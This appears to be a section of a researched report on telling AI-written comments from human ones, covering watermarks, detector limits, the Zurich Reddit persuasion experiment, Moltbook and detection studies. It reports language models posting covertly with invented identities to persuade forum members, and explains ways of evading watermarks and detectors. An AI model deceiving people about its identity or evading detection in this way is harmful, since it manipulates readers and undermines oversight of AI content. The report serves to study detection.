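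Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which only about three in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed. The longer text easily exceeds it, but the library comment, which has only 23 words, does not. At 72% green, a text needs about 83 words to reach the threshold. A 25-word comment needs 23 green words to reach it.

Lowering the threshold to 2.2 would catch the short comment, but it would also flag about 2.2% of unmarked 25-word comments, which would contain 18 or more green words by chance. In a forum with 10,000 such comments, all written by humans, that is about 220 false accusations. The standard formula for converting z into a probability gives only 1.4%, because it approximates the count with a smooth bell curve. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) makes the same general point, that relying on z leads to more false positives than expected.

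Software can sometimes detect even short texts. One example in the paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues has 36 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Nine green tokens would be expected by chance, but the text contained 28, giving a z-score of 7.4. Detection at this length requires a strong preference for green tokens and a subject that leaves the model plenty of choice. In a test on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, the method detected 98.4%. Most of the failures were predictable passages, including some that the model had memorised from human writing.

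Repetition can cause a false positive too. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes the full name ten times scores ten green words. Counting each repeated pair only once fixes this, but it leaves even fewer words to analyse in a comment that is mostly a slogan.

### Google's SynthID-Text

Google was, or believed it was, the first company to use a text watermark on a large scale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot.

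SynthID-Text watermarks text by choosing each word in a knockout tournament. In a small version, the model draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. A secret key and the last four tokens determine three scoring rules, each of which scores every candidate 0 or 1. The candidates compete in pairs over three rounds, each decided by a different rule, with ties broken at random. The winner becomes the next word and is likely to have scored well on all three rules. To detect the watermark, a program with the key checks whether the average score of all the words in a text is unusually high.

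In this form, the tournament leaves each word's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible scoring rules. Google compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers in an experiment with nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality. The experiment did not measure how often the watermark could be found in a short comment.

Like the green list, SynthID-Text works better on longer texts and on subjects where many different words would fit. If seven of the eight candidates are the same word, the tournament can hardly change the outcome. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models and models trained on people's ratings tend to have fewer likely choices for the next word. Progress in AI may therefore make text harder to watermark.

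Google still applies its SynthID watermark, and Anthropic states that it marks text from supported Claude models launched in the European Union since 2 August 2026. But readers and moderators have had little chance to check for these marks. According to PPC Land, Google launched a public checking portal in May 2025. Google promised in its *SynthID Detector* announcement that text detection would follow within weeks, but in 2026 the portal still handled only images, video and audio. Google has published the code for its text detector, but the detector can find a watermark only if the user has its secret key.

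Watermark detection also misses text from models that don't add a watermark. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argue that every major model would need a watermark for the method to prevent misuse, since a dishonest user can switch to a model without one. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out, because they control how the model selects words. A watermark is therefore good evidence that a model wrote the text, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a person did.

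Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an attacker can also cause false positives. By querying a watermarked model many times, the attacker can learn which words its watermark makes more frequent, then write a text that the detector will attribute to the model. They suggest that someone could use this to embarrass a developer with offensive text its model never produced.

A company could instead keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the collection for a suspicious comment. This needs no pattern in the words, but it requires storing users' conversations and works only for that company's models. Rewording a text, by hand or with another model, generally makes it harder to detect with any of these methods.

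### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on any possible detector. The limit depends on how much human and machine writing overlap, which they measure by total variation distance (TV).

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between AI and human texts that any rule for sorting texts into two groups could produce. One such rule, "contains repetition", produced a gap of 5.6 percentage points for the profiles that Jakesch and colleagues studied. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) writes TV as the maximum, over every set of texts E, of |P(human text is in E) − P(machine text is in E)|. TV is 0 if people and models produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

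A detector is also a rule for sorting texts. The share of machine texts it catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. A detector that flags 1% of human texts when TV is 0.2 can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Applying this limit at every possible threshold and calculating the area under the resulting curve gives the bound on AUROC, the measure used for DetectGPT:

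AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The best possible score is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 when TV is 0.2, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875 when TV is 0.5.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text a detector can catch if it flags 1% of human text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column is more useful to a moderator than the AUROC. If TV is 0.5 and the forum tolerates only 1% false positives, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.875 must miss almost half of all machine-written comments.

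The proof does not show that TV is small for any actual model. Nobody can measure TV directly because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve. To support this, they trained small models on artificial text with known probabilities, and estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2 after reducing its vocabulary to five groups of words. Larger models had a smaller TV in both cases. These tests were very simplified and do not show what happens with a modern chatbot.

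Mitchell and colleagues dispute the assumption. DetectGPT still worked well on the largest models they could test, and they suggest that TV may have little to do with a model's size. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, which is a different goal from imitating the full range of human writing.

The results for Binoculars support this view, at least for long documents in a chatbot's normal style. Under the bound, a detector can catch 90% of machine texts while flagging almost no human ones only if TV is at least about 0.9 for those texts. But an operator who trains a model to copy a particular forum could make TV much smaller. A watermark increases TV by making the model's word choices less like a person's in a way that someone with the key can measure.

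### One comment or a whole account

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound but dispute that detection must become unreliable. A moderator investigating a Twitter account can read hundreds of its posts, which together can provide a lot of evidence even if each one provides little.

If a feature appears in 60% of machine-written comments and 40% of human ones, a moderator who uses it to judge a single comment is right 60% of the time. If an account has 25 independent comments and the moderator checks whether the feature appears in most of them, the accuracy rises to about 85%. With 101 comments, it is about 98%.

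Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if human and machine texts differ at all and the samples are independent, the total variation distance (TV) between whole collections approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of samples a detector needs increases in proportion to 1/TV², so it needs about four times as many when the difference between single texts is half as large. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. A longer text helps in much the same way, because each sentence adds some evidence.

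The two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound limits what anyone can learn from a single comment, and the reply concerns how quickly that limit rises with more text. For a comment of 20 or 30 words the limit may be low, and a better detector can't raise it. An account with several hundred comments is much easier to judge, even before a moderator considers its posting rate or self-description.

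The assumption of independence is a serious weakness, though. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to related texts, such as sentences on one topic, and find that a detector needs more of them than it would if they were independent. One person's comments are also related because they share that person's habits. If a detector mistakes someone's plain second-language English for machine text once, it will probably make the same mistake in the next hundred comments, and the extra text will make it more confident in the wrong answer. The calculation also assumes that a single source wrote everything, but many people use a chatbot for only some of their comments.

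An operator can also avoid building up a posting history. Thegentlemetre left a long record on one Reddit account, but Max Weiss's bot submitted its comments as if they came from different people, so anyone who suspected one comment had no obvious way to find the rest. The comment about legalised theft came from an account that had never posted before, so a detector would have only the comment's 23 words to analyse.

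## 2024 to 2026: machines posing as people on Reddit, people posing as machines on Moltbook

When a comment is too short to judge by its wording, readers can consider where it appeared. The Reddit debating forum r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI-generated comments, so its members had good reason to think they were arguing with people. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, claimed to let only AI agents post, so visitors assumed that machines wrote its posts. However, some of the Reddit comments were AI-generated, and people wrote some of the Moltbook posts.

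### The Zurich experiment

Members of r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, even partly, they award its author a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used the forum, which had about 3.8 million members, to test how persuasive language models are. Their anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the procedure:

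1. A model discarded posts that could not be answered without knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas.
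3. The software generated 16 replies, and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts. They then discarded posts that had since been deleted, which left 478.

| Source of the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
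|---|---|---|
| Models, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Models, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Models, community aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| People | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Personalised replies did hardly any better than generic ones, so profiling the members apparently gained the researchers very little. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling prompt, in which the researchers falsely told the model that these users had given informed consent.

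The comparison with people is less fair than the table suggests. The researchers planned to let the models make up a persona with past experiences, but not lie about facts or real events. Willison pointed out that debaters, human or machine, who may invent their life stories might beat those who stick to the truth. The models often used this freedom. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity.

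The success rate also depends on which comments one counts. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments over the whole experiment, or about 8%. That is less than half the rate in the generic and personalised conditions but nearly three times the human rate. The discarded posts may explain part of the difference, since someone who soon deletes a post has little time to award a delta. Excluding such posts is reasonable if the human figure also excludes them, but the abstract does not specify whether it does.

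### Invented lives and a formal complaint

Some of the invented identities were distressing. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account, flippitjiBBer, that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another, genevievestrome, that criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Such details probably made the comments more persuasive, and probably also made them seem more human, as first-person speech and family topics did in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments.

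The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it ended. The moderators told members on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), which also described the ethics complaint they had filed with the university. They wanted an apology and asked the university to prevent publication. They also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the ethics commission, which had authorised arguments based on values.

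The commission replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator but had no legal power to stop publication. The university considered the risks minimal and the insights too important to suppress. A moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first, but could not accept researchers actively manipulating its members.

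Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a ...". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to 404 Media. They wrote in their abstract that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. According to the university, however, the committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

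### Why nobody complained about AI

According to the abstract, members of r/ChangeMyView "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. The researchers took this as confirmation that people struggle to distinguish AI text from human text, and as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. Both claims may be true, but the members' silence is weak evidence for them.

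The forum's rules seem to have discouraged public accusations. When the moderators announced the experiment, they explained that members could discuss its fake AI accounts without breaking Rule 3, which would have been unnecessary if the rules normally allowed such accusations. Members could still report suspicious comments privately to the moderators, but the abstract gives no figures for private reports.

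A rule like this is sensible when AI comments are rare. The researchers estimated that their accounts posted 10 to 15 times a day in a forum that averaged 7,000 posts a day, or at most about 0.2% of the total. If there were no other AI comments, a member who never suspected anyone would have been right at least 99.8% of the time. A detector that caught 90% of AI comments and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones would have flagged about 70 human comments a day to catch 13 or 14 AI ones.

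Members also saw a careful operator's selection rather than the models' typical output, as readers of Max Weiss's comments in Idaho had. Each comment had beaten 15 others in a tournament, and a researcher had reviewed it for harmful content. The reviewer would presumably also have stopped a comment that mentioned being a language model or broke off mid-sentence. The random delay removed another clue, the speed that had given away thegentlemetre on r/AskReddit.

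Reddit had blocked most of the accounts early on. The researchers said they tried to launch 34 accounts and that Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else, according to Ho (2025), *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The moderators' announcement does not give these figures but is consistent with them, since it lists 13 active accounts, the number that should remain, and mentions others that Reddit had removed for violating its terms of service. Lee said that the company had detected many of the fake accounts, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

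Members could hardly object to posts that Reddit had hidden from them, so their silence is mainly evidence about the 13 accounts that were not banned. Administrata, a site that reposted 404 Media's reporting, attributes the bans to automated spam filters. Such filters may react to how a new account behaves instead of what it writes, so the bans do not prove that Reddit's software recognised AI writing.

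The deltas are somewhat better evidence that members were fooled. Few members of a forum that bans bots would knowingly have thanked a bot for sharing childhood memories, although a person can find an argument convincing regardless of who wrote it.

### A forum for machines

Moltbook resembled Reddit, but its operator claimed that "no humans are allowed" to post. People could read it, and within days they were sharing screenshots of AI agents that seemed to discuss their own consciousness, invent a secret language and declare humanity obsolete. Some agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning a runaway advance of AI.

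Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to text files its owner can edit. These files describe the agent's personality and contain instructions for it to follow whenever the program wakes it, on a schedule called its heartbeat. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that the owner therefore determines what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it discusses, although some owners allow more freedom than others.

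An alarming post, such as a manifesto, could therefore have several origins. An agent might write it at its scheduled time, or because its owner had just asked for it. A person could also write it without a language model and post it through an agent's account.

### Ning Li's test of posting times

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate scheduled posts from those that people had prompted. Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site no more than once every four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, while an owner who intervened would do so at odd times. The measure is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts:

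coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

If an account leaves gaps of 4, 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 4 hours between posts, the average gap is 4 hours and the coefficient of variation is about 0.1. Gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 11, 0.5 and 8 hours have the same average, but their coefficient is above 1. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Li counted only posts, because agents may comment at any time in response to others.

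The data covered 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to count as autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced and the rest fell in between. An earlier version of the study, which Desmarais reported on for Euronews in *AI or human?*, put these shares at 27%, 37% and 37%.

Li then looked for the first post on each of six subjects that had attracted attention and compared how common each subject was before and after a shutdown of the site.

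| Subject | Timing of the first account | Fall after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human involvement |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human involvement |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human involvement |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Human involvement |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site's instructions |
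| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

The shutdown served as a natural experiment because it might affect the two kinds of account differently. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after a security breach and cancelled every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when it restarted on 3 February. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and concluded that accounts under close human control had returned first.

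### Problems with the timing evidence

The natural experiment is weaker than it looks. Li says in discussing it that human-influenced accounts returned first, but says in another passage that scheduled agents resumed before their owners came back, because they needed no manual reconnection. The second account also conflicts with the statement that all the tokens had been reset. If either order can count as confirmation, the shutdown is a poor test. The overall figure of 36.9% also seems to come from the earlier version of the study, since the later one classifies 54.8% of accounts as irregular.

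The shutdown may also have distorted the measure. Li calls it a 44-hour gap, but the times given for its start and end are almost 68 hours apart. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second, but no others. If the shutdown stayed in the data, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for the rest of the fortnight would have a coefficient of about 1.6 because of that one long gap, and would count as human-influenced. Many accounts that posted soon after the restart had presumably also posted before the shutdown, so the gap alone could make them look irregular.

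An agent's own choices can also make its timing less regular. If it wakes on a fixed schedule and posts on a random share p of those occasions, its coefficient of variation will tend towards √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three times out of four. Without any human intervention, an agent that posts one time in four would score about 0.87 and land in the middle group.

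Technical faults have the same effect. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that its researchers ran on Moltbook every 20 minutes. When sessions hit server or site limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. Someone who saw only the posting times might have suspected that a person wrote the posts. The four-hour schedule was evidently not universal, since Li's autonomous accounts typically posted 11.3 times a day, and an agent that checked the site every four hours and posted once each time would post only six times.

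Li's conclusions about the viral subjects also call for caution. Li traced each subject with keywords, so the first account to use a word may not have written the post that became famous. The account behind the first hostile post had an intermediate coefficient of 0.88, and Li attributed the subject to people because it became much rarer after the restart. But a decline alone does not show that a person wrote the posts. Talk of "my human" fell more steeply than talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency, and Li attributed that fall to a disruption of the site's automatic suggestions.

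Li also relied partly on style, arguing that Crustafarianism's absurd humour and precise numbers were signs of a human author. But a language model can produce both on request, and experiments with GPT-3 had already shown that such judgements are unreliable.

Li acknowledges some of these limits. Li had no posts of known origin to check the classifications against, and 82% of accounts had posted too rarely for the method to work. Li completed the study in less than three weeks, with extensive use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. The results suggest that many accounts, including some that started famous topics, did not post on an undisturbed four-hour schedule, but they do not establish that people wrote those posts.

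### What very fast posting shows

Timing is more convincing evidence of coordination. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February, which made up about a third of those Li collected in the first ten days. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Independent agents are very unlikely to have done this by chance. Li first attributes all four accounts to a single operator, but also considers several operators possible because the comments were so varied.

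Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, draws a nearly opposite conclusion from Moltbook's timestamps, which are precise to less than a second. Lewis presents three agents whose "machine signatures" are meant to rule out human control. Distinguishing the program that posts from the person who directs it makes the two interpretations easier to reconcile. No one can type several thoughtful comments in a second, so that speed indicates software, but a person may still have told the software what to write, as spammers do.

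### Owners and impostors

The security company Wiz found stronger evidence of human control in Moltbook's database, which the site had left exposed. Desmarais reports that about 17,000 human accounts owned the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone who found the database could also take over any agent and post as that agent.

The leak proves that people could pose as agents, but not how often they did. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article reporting that people posing as bots posted many of the viral comments. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, traced several famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) examines propaganda in 673,127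 posts and warns that some of the content may come from people imitating agents.

Peter Girnus, an American product manager, claimed on X that he had posed as an AI agent called "Agent #847,291" on Moltbook and posted a manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans". It became one of the site's most viral posts. Girnus said he had thought the impersonation would be funny, and joked that it was the year's best evidence of human-level AI.

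If Girnus was telling the truth, this was a case of Poe's law in which readers mistook his unmarked parody of a hostile AI for an AI's real opinion. But his account rests on his own post on X, which has the same joking tone and could itself be a joke. Li's results don't settle the matter, because an intermediate posting pattern could come from either a person or a machine.

### The same comment in two places

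If the comment about legalised theft had appeared on r/ChangeMyView, most readers would probably have assumed an angry person wrote it. On Moltbook, the same 23 words might have circulated in a screenshot about machines that wanted to close humanity's libraries. On both forums, readers interpreted comments according to the rule about who could post, before looking closely at the text.

Reading the text more closely would not have helped much. Li found no significant association between an account's posting pattern and features of its text such as promotional language or exaggerated talk of being an AI. On Reddit, Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI comments appealed to authority more often than human counter-arguments did and were more adversarial. But those are averages over an archive of comments already known to be AI-generated, and plenty of people argue that way too.

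Evidence from outside the comments distinguished human posters from machines, as far as anything did. For r/ChangeMyView, that evidence is strong because the researchers admitted what they had done and handed over a list of their accounts. The evidence for Moltbook is patchier. It consists of an exposed database, posting times with several possible explanations, and a confession that may be a joke. Ordinary readers could see the posting times but not login records or ownership data.

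Readers can infer who is posting from a site's rules only if someone can enforce them. Moltbook let anyone with the right key post as an agent. Reddit enforced its rules better, hiding 21 of the Zurich accounts within two weeks, but it missed the other 13, which kept arguing with members for months.

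## 2025 and 2026: how well people and software judge comments, and how much AI text they find

On r/ChangeMyView and Moltbook, readers relied mainly on each site's rules to guess who was posting. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how well people and detectors judge text when they have little other information. Some also used detectors to estimate how much of the content on Reddit, LinkedIn and similar sites comes from language models. Text length matters in nearly all of these studies, and most comments are short.

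### Practised readers and long articles

In 2021, readers identified GPT-3's writing no better than chance. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people who often write with chatbots to judge 300 non-fiction articles in English and explain each verdict in a paragraph. Some of the articles were by people and some by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. A majority vote of five of these readers was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or rewritten to seem human. Most of the detectors in the comparison did worse. The readers, who had no special training, relied heavily on particular words but also noticed subtler features that software has difficulty assessing.

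A comment is harder to judge than an article because it has less room for telltale words, and the 23-word comment about legalised theft may contain none. Majority voting also helped the article readers. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 99% of the time, but someone scrolling through a thread judges alone. The article readers also knew that some of the articles were AI-generated and had to justify each decision, whereas Max Weiss's judges spent only seconds on each comment. The result therefore shows that practice helps with articles, but not how much it helps with comments.

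### Guessing together on r/RealOrAI

Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI decide together whether a photograph, video or recording is real or AI-generated. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) analyses a year of their decisions. The study concerns images and video, not text, so its accuracy figures do not apply to comments, but it does record how suspicion changed in a group that regularly learned the right answers.

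A member who knows where an item came from can post it as a challenge and send the answer privately to the forum's bot. Twelve hours later the bot publishes the answer and a score summarising the other members' judgements. Members can read one another's arguments in the meantime. Elmas had both a score and an answer for 285 challenges, and the community was right about 72.3% of them. Someone who called every item real would have been right 58% of the time. The items were probably harder than average, since people posted them as a test.

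The community judged 55 of the 166 real items (33%) to be AI-generated and missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated ones (20%). Over the year, the odds that it would call a real item AI-generated rose by about 16% a month. It also seemed to get better at recognising AI-generated items, although the trend was just short of statistical significance. The two changes roughly cancelled out. Elmas writes in the introduction that accuracy declined, but reports no significant decline in the results section.

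Members apparently became more likely to call everything "AI". That may be sensible as AI-generated images become more common, but it hurts people who post real ones. About 42% of the items in the test were AI-generated. In a forum where only 5% were AI-generated, the same error rates would make about 11% of the community's "AI" verdicts correct.

Members rarely traced an item to its source, though this was the most informative kind of evidence. Only 4% of their reasoning involved source-tracing, while about 70% concerned how an item looked or sounded. Source-tracing was 4.3 times as prominent in the bot's later summaries of the discussions, so the group gave it more weight than individual members did. The nearest equivalent for a comment is checking the account's history.

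### Tests with comments and threads

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed participants a Reddit post with two comment threads beneath it, one real and one written by a language model, matched in length and structure. The 203 participants whose answers counted picked the real thread in 61% of 1,205 comparisons. They did so 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the other thread and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. The models had minimal instructions to behave like Reddit users and no personality to imitate.

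Readers of a real forum have a harder task than participants in this test, who could compare the two threads and knew that exactly one was AI-generated.

The researchers expected longer threads to be easier to judge but found no significant overall effect. Participants did better on threads of eight comments than on single comments, but their accuracy fell close to chance on threads of 16, perhaps because their attention wandered as they read. By contrast, Chakraborty and colleagues showed that extra text gives software more evidence.

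Afterwards, participants described how they had recognised the AI threads. Bouleimen and colleagues analysed the answers of the 58 participants who had been right at least 80% of the time. About half of these answers mentioned the AI comments' tone, specifically their lack of sarcasm, irony or humour, and about a fifth mentioned their formality. Some participants complained that the AI comments were too long, although the models had been instructed to match the human word counts.

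These 58 people may not have been especially skilled. Participants made about six comparisons each. If everyone had the same 61% chance of being right each time, about a quarter would have scored 80% or more by luck, and the actual share was 29%.

Even so, the answers suggest that the two difficulties in this report's title are connected. A reader who thinks that AI can't be sarcastic will take sarcasm as a sign of a human author, and would probably attribute the comment about legalised theft to a person, whether or not they thought it was a joke. That assumption is unreliable because anyone can ask a model to write sarcastically.

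AI-generated replies are much easier to recognise when they keep the model's usual polite style in a heated argument. Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, had Llama 2 write replies to hateful Reddit posts. It answered one violent tirade by recommending "empathy, understanding, and constructive dialogue". The model's replies were more polite than people's and less specific to the post they answered. A trained classifier distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an F1 score of about 0.99, but the score fell to 0.86 when the researchers had trained Llama 2 further on human replies. The two research assistants who tried the task agreed with each other at least 94% of the time. The researchers concluded that people find the task easy, but the agreement rate doesn't measure how often the assistants were right.

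Readers did worse in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,095 people read short discussion threads and judged which replies came from bots running on GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 2. They were right only 42% of the time. However, the people who wrote the other replies were playing characters, using descriptions written in the same way as the bots' instructions. This may have made their replies seem artificial, so the figure probably understates how well people judge ordinary comments.

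Results from 2026 are not much better. In the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), people distinguished AI text from human text better than chance in only two studies. One used stories in Hungarian. In the other, participants were correct about 85% of the time, but they knew in advance that their conversation partner might be a chatbot. A 2026 working paper on political posts by Sejin Paik and colleagues, cited in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, refers in its title to people's "limited ability to tell the difference".

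### The computational Turing test

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, replaced the human judge with software. Their procedure had three main steps:

1. They collected 20 replies from each of 250 users of X and 492 users of Reddit's r/politics, and from each of 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky.
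2. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, wrote one-sentence replies in the style of these users.
3. The researchers trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and AI replies, then measured its accuracy on replies it had not seen.

If a model imitated people perfectly, the classifier would be right only 50% of the time. The study's two main figures for the classifier's accuracy, at least 85% and 70% to 80%, differ because the researchers put different amounts of effort into disguising the replies.

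The higher figure applies when the model received a description of the user's interests and style, which was the standard method at the time. Adding ten of the user's own replies as examples typically lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2% to 6%. Supplying relevant earlier posts by the same user lowered it by another 2% to 10%. Finally, each model wrote 20 versions of every reply, and a second classifier selected the one most likely to pass as human. This usually lowered the first classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points. After these steps, it was right about 70% to 80% of the time.

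More elaborate methods did not always work better. Describing the user's personality made almost no difference or made things slightly worse, and training a model further on users' replies had mixed results. Text from models without the extra training that turns them into helpful chatbots was the hardest to detect.

Pagan and colleagues measured features such as word length, emoji and toxicity (an automatic rating of how abusive a text is) to find out what still distinguished AI replies from human ones. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model. Chatbots are generally less abusive than people, and comments on r/politics are often hostile. The AI and human replies also differed in how often they contained words for affection, optimism and other positive emotions.

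Many of these differences shrank or disappeared once the models had examples and context. Word length then became the most useful feature, but toxicity remained important and moved up the ranking for X and Reddit. It may have risen only because other differences had shrunk, not because the models became worse at imitating anger.

As the replies became harder to detect, they became less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. This is a serious problem for researchers who want to simulate particular people, which was the study's main concern. It matters much less to someone running a covert account, because those comments only have to sound as if a person wrote them.

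The classifier had two advantages that a moderator would lack. It learned from thousands of labelled replies by the models it had to detect, and half of the replies in its test were AI-generated. If only 5% of replies were AI-generated, and it classified 80% of both human and AI replies correctly, about 17% of the replies it flagged would be AI-generated.

The models are also smaller and older than the leading ones of late 2026. Eight of the nine had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, dates from 2024. Pagan and colleagues found that this larger model's text was no harder to detect than that of the smaller models in its family. They concluded that size does not make a model more human-like, but one large model is weak evidence for that. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports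 that larger models' social media messages tended to be harder to detect. The range of 70% to 80% is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier would do against the best current models.

### Commercial detectors

Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, estimates that the detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. Outside tests suggest that the best commercial detectors have low false-positive rates, but few of these tests used text similar to online comments.

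*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a test of Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on 200 human-written texts from a collection of research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, news articles and Reddit posts. Neither detector flagged any of them, but 200 texts are too few to confirm Pangram's estimated false-positive rate. A detector with a rate of 1.5%, 150 times Pangram's estimate, would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 200.

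The false-positive rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. Both companies' detectors can label a text "human", "AI" or "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports very low false-positive rates for the "AI" label on essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence verdicts. A moderator who treats "mixed" as proof of AI use is therefore using a much less accurate test than the one advertised.

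Good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 108 of the first group and 10 of the second. Given Pangram's other results, it seems more likely that GPTZero missed AI-generated articles than that Pangram wrongly flagged human ones. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and ranked Pangram first overall. Another detector, Originality.ai, caught more AI text but also flagged more human text.

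The largest test on social media posts used EditLens, a free detector that Pangram developed with other researchers. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, EditLens classified 6.56% of 109,355 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words as "AI-generated", even though all of them predated ChatGPT's release. That is more than 600 times the false-positive rate Pangram estimates for its commercial product.

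This does not disprove Pangram's estimate, because the two products are different. Pew Research Center ran a free and a commercial Pangram detector on web pages and found that some of the largest differences between their results were on pages from before ChatGPT, where the commercial version's estimates were very low. Evidently, one detector's error rate can't be used to estimate another's, even when the same company makes both.

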